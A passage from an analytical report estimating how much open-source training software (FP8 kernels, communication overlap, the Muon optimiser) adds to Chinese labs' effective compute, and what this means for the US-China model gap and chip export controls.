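BAAI, a non-profit research institute, develops FlagOS with Chinese chipmakers to spare each lab the work that Ant had to do. FlagOS includes the Triton kernel library FlagGems, the compiler FlagTree, the communication library FlagCX and the training framework FlagScale. FlagGems can replace PyTorch's standard operations, so developers don't have to rewrite their models for each chip.

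As with TileLang, shared source code does not guarantee good speed. It also does not guarantee the same training results. *Every FLOP Counts* cites FlagScale on the differences between makers' software, and Ant's experience suggests that matching kernels are only the first step. A lab would still have to check the whole training program on each type of chip.

### Reliance on American open-source projects

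Most of these projects depend on software that American companies started. PyTorch, which came from Meta, underlies nearly all of them, and FlagGems uses Triton, which OpenAI released. Alibaba's and Huawei's extensions, Moonshot's released optimiser code and slime are all built on Megatron-LM, which verl and DLRover can also use. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported 52 per cent of peak throughput on 3,072 GPUs with a model of a trillion weights. Chinese labs could build on that work without repeating it.

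Labs can keep using the versions they have already downloaded, but they depend on the original developers for improvements, and an update can make training less efficient. According to *Dion3* (2026), older versions of PyTorch and Megatron-LM happened to store optimiser data in long continuous blocks, which kept most matrices whole and let Muon run on many chips with little overhead. Later versions dropped that arrangement.

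American developers benefit from the Chinese work too. Nvidia has added Muon to its Megatron software, Microsoft's DeepSpeed supports it, and ByteDance has said it wants to contribute veScale's features to PyTorch.

Huawei's MindSpore is the main Chinese alternative to PyTorch. China Telecom used MindSpore for Xing4.1, but for reinforcement learning it still relied on SGLang, a project started by researchers in the United States.

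## How much effective compute the software adds

A restricted lab can combine code from several of these projects, for example DeepSeek's 8-bit kernels and Moonshot's optimiser. The total gain is smaller than the separate speedups suggest, because some of them save the same time. A formula helps to keep the parts separate:

effective compute = chips × time × peak rate × utilisation × algorithmic gain

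The first four factors give the number of operations the chips do. The algorithmic gain is the number of operations an older method would need to produce the same model, divided by the number the new method needs. An optimiser that reaches the same loss with 20 per cent fewer operations has a gain of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

Software cannot add chips or raise their peak rates, but it can let a training run use a faster rate, such as FP8 instead of BF16. It also raises utilisation by overlapping communication with computation, speeding up kernels and saving memory. Restarting failed runs faster adds only a little computing time. Optimisers and model designs provide the algorithmic gain.

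### Why the separate speedups do not multiply

Suppose a BF16 training step takes 100 milliseconds, half of it computation and half communication, with no overlap. Using FP8 alone cuts the computation from 50 milliseconds to 40, which makes the step 1.11 times as fast. Overlapping computation and communication alone makes it twice as fast. A lab that does both still waits 50 milliseconds for the communication, so the step is still only twice as fast, not the 2.22 times that multiplying the two gains would give. In practice FP8 also shrinks the messages, which recovers part of the difference.

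PyTorch's test with Nebius showed a milder version of this. DeepEP alone made training 32 per cent faster, and adding 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) raised the total gain to 41 per cent. FP8 therefore made training only 7 per cent faster than DeepEP alone, less than the 10 to 25 per cent that Nvidia reports for FP8.

The speedups from memory-saving methods also overlap, because most of these methods speed up training by letting the chips recompute less. Full recomputation adds a third to the arithmetic, so avoiding it can make the arithmetic at most a third faster, however many of these methods a lab uses.

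V3 used about 35 per cent of its chips' BF16 peak. That figure already includes the effect of FP8, so doubling it because the run used FP8 would count that effect twice.

Algorithmic improvements also save less computation together than their separate gains would suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known improvements. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in computation compared with an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured reduction from the full set was 7.9-fold.

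### DeepSeek-V3 in full

DeepSeek-V3 is the best case for checking how much effective compute software adds, because DeepSeek published nearly all the numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2,664,000 H800 GPU-hours for pretraining alone.

operations: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴

chip-seconds: 2,664,000 × 3,600 ≈ 9.59 × 10⁹

rate per chip: 3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

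That is 35 per cent of the H800's BF16 peak and 17 per cent of its FP8 peak. The earlier figure of 327 trillion is lower because it divides the same operations by all 2,788,000 chip-hours, including those spent on later training stages. In the formula, DeepSeek's values are 2,048 chips, 54 days, a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 35 per cent.

The estimate of 222 billion operations per token (6 × 37 billion) leaves out attention. Zhao and colleagues put V3's full training compute at about 250 billion operations per token. With that figure, the whole run averaged 386 trillion operations per second, almost the same as the 385 trillion DeepSeek measured when it timed individual steps. Either the run lost very little time to faults or DeepSeek left the lost hours out of its total.

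DeepSeek also reports 432 trillion operations per second, or 44 per cent of the BF16 peak. This figure counts the whole attention matrix, although nearly half of it is never needed because each token attends only to earlier tokens. V3's utilisation therefore ranges from 17 to 44 per cent depending on the convention, and two labs' figures are comparable only if both used the same convention.

### V3 compared with a BF16 run on H100s

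Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 on H100s, which differ from H800s mainly in their faster links. The table applies the 6 × N × D formula to both runs, using Meta's published token count and GPU-hours for Llama.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | up to 16,384 H100s |
| Main number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
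| Chip-hours | 2.66 million | 30.84 million |
| Operations per second per chip | 343 trillion | 341 trillion |
| Share of BF16 peak | 35% | 35% |
| Chip-hours per trillion tokens | 180,000 | 1,980,000 |

DeepSeek got as much arithmetic out of each H800 as Meta got out of each H100. Software made up for the H800's slower links, at least for this model on this cluster. But FP8 helped DeepSeek do this. DeepSeek's utilisation was 17 per cent of the peak for the number format it mainly used, compared with 35 per cent for Meta.

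The comparison is not quite fair to either lab. Meta's cluster was eight times as large as DeepSeek's, which means more faults and longer waits for the slowest chip. But Llama uses all its weights for every token, so it avoids the exchanges between experts that made V3 hard to run.

The bottom row shows that nearly all of V3's saving came from its model design. Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours per token as V3. Zhao and colleagues count 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama, 9.8 times as many as for V3. The remaining factor of 1.12 is the difference in speed per chip once attention is included. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a type that was well known before its release.

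### The claim of a 45-fold speedup

*Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), from the National Security Data and Policy Institute at the University of Virginia, cited a far larger figure. It warned that it would be slow and expensive to buy H800s, rebuild DeepSeek's kernels and observe "the claimed ∼45x training speedup". The paper did not say who had claimed this speedup, what the baseline was or how it was calculated.

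DeepSeek's kernels cannot have made H800s 45 times as fast. If they had, the chips would previously have managed only 7.6 trillion operations per second, or 0.8 per cent of their BF16 peak, and ordinary open software did many times better than that. Even at its full FP8 peak, which no training run comes near, an H800 would be only about six times as fast as Meta's H100s were in BF16.

NSDPI may have reached a figure near 45 by multiplying headline figures, though this is a guess and not its own account. V3 uses one-eighteenth of its weights for each token, FP8 doubles the peak rate, and better overlap adds another 25 per cent, which gives 18 × 2 × 1.25 = 45. This calculation would credit software with the doubled FP8 rate on the chip's datasheet. It would also compare V3 with a model that uses all 671 billion weights for every token and would presumably be better than V3.

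NSDPI's more careful conclusion holds up. It calculated that DeepSeek's methods could produce the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, and the arithmetic above agrees.

### Low, central and high estimates

The estimates below are for open code alone. They rest on these assumptions:

- The lab pretrains a large mixture-of-experts model on Hopper chips. Without the newer code, it would use BF16, the AdamW optimiser and older open tools such as Megatron-LM.
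- The model design stays the same, so savings from using experts or compressed attention do not count.
- FP8 does not make the finished model worse.
- The lab can install everything and make it work together, and the time its engineers spend on this is free.
- The optimiser's gain multiplies with the others, because it reduces the number of operations and they reduce the time each one takes.

| Source of gain | Low | Central | High |
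|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Overlapped and faster communication | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| Memory savings | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.125 |
| Muon optimiser | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
| Product | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

For 8-bit arithmetic, the low figure is the 1 per cent gain from the best BF16 settings to the best FP8 settings on 256 Hopper GPUs. The high figure is the top of Nvidia's range, and the central figure is the bottom of that range, to allow for some overlap with the communication gain.

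The low estimate for communication applies to a lab whose own code already overlaps communication with computation. The central estimate is a judgement. PyTorch measured 1.32, but from a slow starting system, so 1.20 seems safer. The high estimate comes from V3's timings. Of the 19.9 seconds in a step, 14.0 went to pairs of passes that computed and communicated at once. If communication takes as long as computation, as DeepSeek estimated, running them one after the other would have added 14.0 seconds and made the step 1.7 times as long. No lab would accept that for long, and Megatron-LM users already had some overlap before DeepSeek's release.

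Memory savings range from zero, on a large cluster with spare memory, to Zhejiang Lab's 12.5 per cent on 256 GPUs. The central value assumes memory is a modest constraint.

For Muon, the low figure uses the 1.1-fold speedup in the more carefully tuned comparison. The central figure assumes that Muon saves 20 per cent of the operations, and the high figure assumes 30 per cent. All three subtract 1 to 3 per cent for Muon's extra work. This row is the least certain because nobody has compared the two optimisers at the scale of the largest models.

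The central estimate is that the software multiplies effective compute by 1.7, which would be equivalent to about 1,400 extra chips for a lab with 2,048. DeepSeek did not use Muon for V3, and without Muon the central estimate falls to 1.39. Without that 1.39-fold gain, V3's pretraining would have taken 75 days instead of 54.

As a rough check, Ant Group's published costs suggest that its fastest chips performed about 208 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek's performed 1.6 times as many. That ratio is above the central estimate of the gain without Muon and well below the high estimate of 2.4, so the central estimate may be slightly low for a lab with ordinary software.

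The high estimate, by contrast, almost certainly double-counts some gains. If its component gains interfered with each other as much as the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the estimate would fall from 3.4 to about 2.3.

None of these figures carries over directly to Huawei's chips. The Ascend 910C has no FP8 units, so the gain in the first row would not apply. But labs often start with much worse software on Huawei's chips, which leaves more to gain. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute raised utilisation on V4-Pro from 11.7 to 34.2 per cent, a factor of 2.9, mostly through its own tuning. A gain that large reflects the recipe it started with more than what another lab could add to a system that already works.

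The estimates also leave out text generation, where the gains can be far greater. With V4's small cache, the 16 H20s in the earlier example could hold about 50 times as many long texts as with an ordinary cache. Reinforcement learning would also benefit, but the benefit depends so much on answer length and chip type that a single multiplier would mean little.

### Estimates of all algorithmic progress

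Open code is one small part of a broader trend, in which developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the pace. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and then fitted

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

where k shows how much extra computation helps and b shows how good the algorithms are. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

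e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimates are very uncertain, mainly because of k. The central estimate is 5x a year for the first Llama generation, 4x for the second and 20x for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues put the overall range at 1x to 50x.

If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, the central gain of 1.7 equals between three and four months of progress, the low estimate about two weeks and the high one about eight months. These comparisons only give a sense of size, because Ho and colleagues count operations, not time. FP8, overlap and memory savings change how fast a chip does its operations, so they hardly affect the sixfold figure. Of the four rows in the table, only Muon counts as algorithmic progress in their sense, and a 20 per cent saving equals about six weeks of progress.

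The rest of the sixfold gain comes from better data, model designs and post-training, including reinforcement learning. Some labs publish these improvements as papers, while others do not publish them.

Estimates are higher for catching up with a level that someone has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level with the least computation between 2023 and 2025, and found gains of 16 to 60 times a year. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The developers of those two models are widely thought to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, which makes any later model, such as DeepSeek V3 compared with Llama, look like a large gain in efficiency. *GATE* (2025), a paper on modelling AI automation,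 gives a more general reason why estimates for catching up are higher: training on a stronger model's answers can reproduce its abilities with little computation, but does less to advance the frontier.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in small and large runs, but note that they had too little data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues tested it, and their results matter to any lab with a limited supply of chips.

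One study started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the improvements it tested explained less than a factor of ten. The efficiency advantage of today's transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of computation, the results could account for a factor of 3,360. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, because the largest model trained for it had 29 million weights.

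Some researchers conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than it has helped smaller ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them, so capabilities would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were working on large runs, and researchers with fewer chips might find different methods.

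The size of this overestimate depends on how often someone measures. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. If the company had used its new methods but kept to 10²⁵ operations, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the resulting model, a 2.5-fold gain. The 2.5-fold figure is the relevant one for a lab whose chip supply is not growing.

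Scale is probably a minor problem for the code in this estimate. FP8 and overlap are most useful in big runs, and V3 and Kimi K2 are already big. Gundlach and colleagues found little sign that the advantage of one common optimiser over another changed with scale. They did not include Muon in that test, however, and the evidence on Muon suggests that its advantage may shrink at larger scale.

### Kaplan's figures for 2026

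Progress may now be faster than sixfold. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The faster fall does not translate directly into effective compute, because OpenAI's spending on training also changed.

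Anthropic released its own loss figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss reflects only pretraining and misses what reinforcement learning adds. For example, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.5. The estimate of 1.7 also covers only pretraining, so it too leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning.

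According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

By the usual formula, V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 each took about 10²⁵ operations to pretrain. That is within a factor of about ten of Anthropic's ceiling, a smaller gap than the difference in resources would suggest. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.7-fold gain from open code would close less than a quarter of a tenfold gap.

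Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run. Labs find better algorithms by trying many that fail. The total stock of chips therefore matters more than the size of any one run.

### The gap in chip stocks

No public count covers all the chips that American and Chinese labs hold, but two rough comparisons are possible.

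The first comparison uses this year's production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output has the arithmetic performance of 880,000 H100s and that Nvidia's has 26 times as much. Not all of Nvidia's chips go to American labs, and Chinese labs also use chips from other Chinese makers and licensed, smuggled and older Nvidia chips. If each of the ten approved buyers received 100,000 H200s, the ratio would fall to about 12.

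The second compares DeepSeek with Anthropic. SemiAnalysis, which Allen cites, estimated that DeepSeek had 60,000 Nvidia chips in early 2025, in servers worth $1.63 billion. Measured by 16-bit arithmetic speed, those chips equal about 28,000 H100s. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install would add the equivalent of about 81,000, bringing the total to about 110,000. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, that amount would rent about 2.3 million H100s around the clock for the quarter, or about 21 times DeepSeek's planned total.

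The table shows how far each estimate of the software gain would reduce these ratios if only the Chinese side had the software.

| Comparison | Chips alone | Low (1.1) | Central (1.7) | High (3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output to Huawei's, 2026 | 26 | 24 | 15 | 8 |
| Anthropic's computing power to DeepSeek's | 21 | 19 | 12 | 6 |

These terms are generous, because American labs can download the same code, yet the high estimate still leaves a gap of six to eight times. Both rows also apply gains measured on Nvidia chips to supplies that are largely or entirely Huawei's. The second row is rougher because Anthropic pays unpublished prices for several kinds of chip and uses much of its capacity to serve customers. Its spending is also growing quickly. By You's figures, Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in all of 2023, which implies growth of about fourfold a year. At that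 rate, its spending rises by a factor of 1.7 in less than five months.

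## Whether open code narrows the gap between labs

American labs can download the same efficiency software as Chinese ones, so it narrows the gap only if Chinese labs gain more from it. Policy specialists have argued about this since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

### The argument over DeepSeek

Nine days after the release, *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI. Brookings reasoned that labs with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers must because they have fewer. By this reasoning, once China also makes leading chips, it will have both efficient algorithms and computing power.

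*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) had already made a similar argument about Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent says it trained on H20s. Tencent's scripts show that the company used a mixture of experts, 16-bit arithmetic, direct transfers between GPUs and a library that splits the whole training state across chips. The paper concludes that better software can sidestep a limit on TPP.

The Tencent example is weaker than it looks. The H20 is said to have three quarters of the H100's performance, but its rated arithmetic speed is only 15 per cent of the H100's, so Tencent probably needed far more chips or far more time than a lab with H100s would have. The software also came largely from American companies. Microsoft wrote the DeepSpeed library and Google introduced the BF16 format, and labs with better chips could use both.

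RAND, in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), and CSIS, in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, defended the controls. They argue that efficiency improves with or without controls, because every lab wants more from its chips. RAND points out that if scarcity produced the best methods, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was obsessed with computing efficiency before the US imposed any controls.

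RAND and CSIS also think a given improvement is worth more to a lab with more chips, which can use it to run more experiments, train a larger model and serve more users. CSIS asks how far Chinese labs would have got with all the chips they wanted. Brookings does not address this question, and nobody can observe the answer. CSIS also notes that Nvidia could not meet demand, so chips it did not sell to China went to other customers, mostly American.

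### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a model in which both sides can be partly right. (Heim later co-wrote the RAND commentary.) They describe a model's performance as

performance = f(g(investment)),

where g turns money into operations and f turns operations into performance. Cheaper chips raise g, and better algorithms raise f. Code that raises utilisation works like cheaper chips, because it gets more operations for the same money.

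Any improvement in efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more labs can reach it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Greater efficiency also means that a given budget buys a better model (the performance effect), so the labs with the largest budgets can reach levels of performance that nobody has reached before.

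Suppose lab A has 100 units of computing power and lab B has 10, and a model that can break into a well-defended network takes 20 units to train. Then someone publishes code that triples effective compute, and both labs adopt it.

| | Lab A | Lab B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute before | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| Effective compute after | 300 | 30 | 10 times |
| Can train the hacking model before (20 units) | yes | no | – |
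| Can train the hacking model after | yes | yes | – |

The ratio between the labs has not changed, but B now has a capability it lacked before. A can now train a model that takes 200 units, which neither lab could do before. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in Ho and colleagues' formula, both labs gain the same number of points.

Open code undermines export controls meant to keep a particular capability from a rival, but not controls meant to preserve a lead, because the lead stays the same when both sides use the code.

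According to Pilz and colleagues, the size and value of a lead depend on the task. If performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, further gains hardly help the leading lab, and the lagging lab catches up. In a direct contest, such as financial trading, even a small lead can be very valuable. They add that large developers have increased their spending faster than small ones, which widens the gap regardless of changes in software.

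### Code that helps one side more

The ratio in the example stays at ten because both labs gain equally. But some code mainly fixes weaknesses of the chips that restricted labs have. Software that hides communication delays does more for an H800 than for an H100, and DeepSeek's Ascend kernels do nothing for a lab that owns only Nvidia chips. Gupta and colleagues describe another case, in which Nvidia's drivers stop its gaming cards from exchanging data directly, although the hardware allows it. In June 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp. published modified drivers that removed the block on the RTX 4090. Data-centre GPUs never had this restriction, so their owners gained nothing.

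If code of this kind tripled B's effective compute and left A's unchanged, A's advantage would fall from 10 times to 3.3 times. But such gains are limited, because even perfect overlap of communication and computation can only make an H800 as good as an H100 for a particular job.

Open code can also narrow the gap if the leading labs already had something equivalent. CSIS says American companies had independently discovered some of DeepSeek's methods and kept them secret. Pilz and colleagues saw this secrecy growing, noting that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

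If A already had the threefold gain in private, its real advantage before publication was 300 to 10, or 30 times. Publication would cut that to 10 times, the ratio of their chips, by ending the secrecy around this method. A lab that kept one improvement private probably has others, so some of the gap due to secrecy would probably remain.

### How far behind the open models are

No index compares restricted labs with unrestricted ones. The nearest substitute is the gap between open-weight and closed models, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American.

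*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* also lists a separate cybersecurity measurement. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A fourth comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

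| What the tests measure | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 |
| Nine public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |

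The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate how capable open models are, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known tests. All these figures also exclude models that the closed labs have not released, so the gap between the labs themselves is probably wider.

If DeepSeek's code had narrowed the gap much, the lag should have shrunk after February 2025, when the lab published most of its training tools. Measurements differ on whether it did. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag peaking at nearly ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, before the code came out. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity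 through most of 2025, which later narrowed.

American open models show that the lag depends on much more than access to chips and open code. Amazon can buy any chip and download the same code, yet its open model Ergo was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, before DeepSeek had published any of its training code.

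### What DeepSeek's founder says about chips

In July 2026 a transcript of an investor meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, circulated in China. 虎嗅's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) printed it with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and that names and numbers could be wrong because speech-recognition software had produced the text.

In the transcript, Liang puts DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 Hopper-class chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American labs have. That is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate for early 2025, which works out to about 28,000 H100s. Liang attributes even the talent gap to a lack of chips, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

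Summaries of the same remarks by Liang Wenfeng differ on the size of the gap. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind and says it is catching up using a twentieth of the computing power. Li's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026) puts China's AI industry as a whole 6 to 18 months behind. Either range is longer than most of the measured lags.

Liang agrees with Brookings about the origin of DeepSeek's efficiency. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *DeepSeek押注AGI路線 創辦人梁文峰：克制本身就是戰略* (2026), he said it came from a shortage of computing power and was never a philosophy. DeepSeek believes that bigger models are better and would build them if it could.

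CSIS quotes Liang already calling chips the bottleneck in July 2024, when DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. He therefore made the complaint before he had the motive of raising money to buy chips.

### MiniMax M4

MiniMax, another Chinese lab, redesigned its latest model around China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). M4, released in early December 2026, has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them per token. MiniMax says the shortage was one of the main things that kept it from using its chips fully, especially as texts got longer.

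M4 saves HBM in two ways. A new form of sparse attention cuts the KV cache for each token to a quarter of its size in the previous version. While the model generates text, the software moves most of that cache to solid-state drives (SSDs) and keeps only an index and the most-used blocks in HBM. SSDs are much slower than HBM, so the software predicts which blocks a layer will need and fetches them while the chip is computing the previous layer. MiniMax says this hides the delay completely.

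The company reports that the new attention mechanism processes input 4.48 times as fast as the old one and generates text 8 times as fast. In the Global Times article *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, Chi and Xu (2026) cite a much larger figure from MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, of a 55-fold rise in overall efficiency in two months. They do not explain what Yan was measuring.

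MiniMax also reports that, when each user receives 100 tokens per second, M4 on Huawei's 950DT has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, which has twice the memory and nearly eight times the arithmetic speed. This result reflects the models more than the chips. M4 would presumably run faster on a GB300 too, so American labs could benefit from the same design, though they need it less because they can get more HBM.

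Generation speed matters for training because models generate text during reinforcement learning, and MiniMax used a fifth as much computing power for M4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. In a talk on 6 December, Yan called efficiency a precondition for advancing the frontier and said MiniMax had rebuilt about 80 per cent of its infrastructure in a year, according to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026).

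Even so, Yan gave M4 only 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint. M4 tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to 有机大橘子 (2026) in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*. Eleven closed models scored higher.

### Rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation

Chinese labs may also have more computing power than their known chips provide. Renting chips is the simplest way to get more. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 Financial Times report that two Chinese companies under US sanctions, iFlytek and SenseTime, had used A100s through a cloud provider. Until the rule of November 2026, the controls didn't cover most renting, so a lab could train a model abroad without importing any chips. Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese labs rent.

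Smuggling grew after the US stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023. CSIS cites mid-2024 interviews by The Information with members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of sales to China worth over $100 million. At about $27,000 per chip, the price implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek's servers, the combined $800 million would buy about 30,000 chips, more than DeepSeek's whole stock by Liang's count. Smugglers probably charged more, which would lower the number. This evidence is two years old and is a weak guide to the scale of smuggling today.

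Distillation also reduces the need for chips. A lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers and gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating that training. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. CSIS calls the evidence quite strong because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. That alone is not conclusive, since a model can learn such phrases from ChatGPT text on the web.

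A lab that relied on distillation would tend to stay some months behind the teacher model and do worse on unfamiliar tests. The measured gaps fit that pattern, but they would also fit a lab that used no distillation, had fewer chips and tuned its models to public benchmarks.

### How many months open code could explain

A rough calculation puts an upper limit on the role of open code. CSIS cites an estimate by Epoch AI that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by 3 a year and additional computing resources by 4.6, or 13.8 together. If the frontier advances at that pace, a lab that differs from the leaders only in its computing power should trail them by

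lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(13.8)

For a lab with a twentieth of the leaders' computing power, the calculated lag is about 14 months, within Liang's range. The measured lags are 3 to 10 months, so other factors seem to have shortened Chinese labs' lag by 4 to 11 months.

By the same formula, the central estimate of the software gain, 1.7-fold, is worth about two and a half months, and the high estimate, 3.4-fold, is worth five and a half. Both figures assume that American labs had nothing comparable. If those labs use the same code or have better code of their own, the open code hardly narrows the gap. I estimate that it narrows the gap by zero to two and a half months.

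The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range for methods American labs already knew, and nearer the top for code that fixes weaknesses in the H800 or Ascend chips.

The inputs are uncertain. The ratio of twenty comes from an unconfirmed transcript, and a ratio of ten would shorten the expected lag to between ten and eleven months. Rented or smuggled chips would shorten it further. If the frontier now advances faster than 13.8-fold a year, the expected lag and the months credited to software both shrink by the same proportion.

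Outsiders cannot tell how many of the remaining months are due to hidden chips, distillation or a lab's own unpublished methods, because labs do not disclose figures such as how many chips they rent and how much of their training text other models wrote. But Meituan and China Telecom say they pretrained models entirely on Chinese chips, and Chi and Xu report that ByteDance did the same with its Seed-OSS models. If these accounts are right, smuggled or rented Nvidia chips did not supply the computing power for those runs, though distillation could still have improved the results.

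## What this means for controls on chips and computing power

For years Chinese labs could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap by controlling the chips that go into the data centres.

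### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the US if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones.

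The limit also applies when a data centre changes its use. An operator that bought chips to serve other customers needs a licence before it passes the limit with Chinese customers. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

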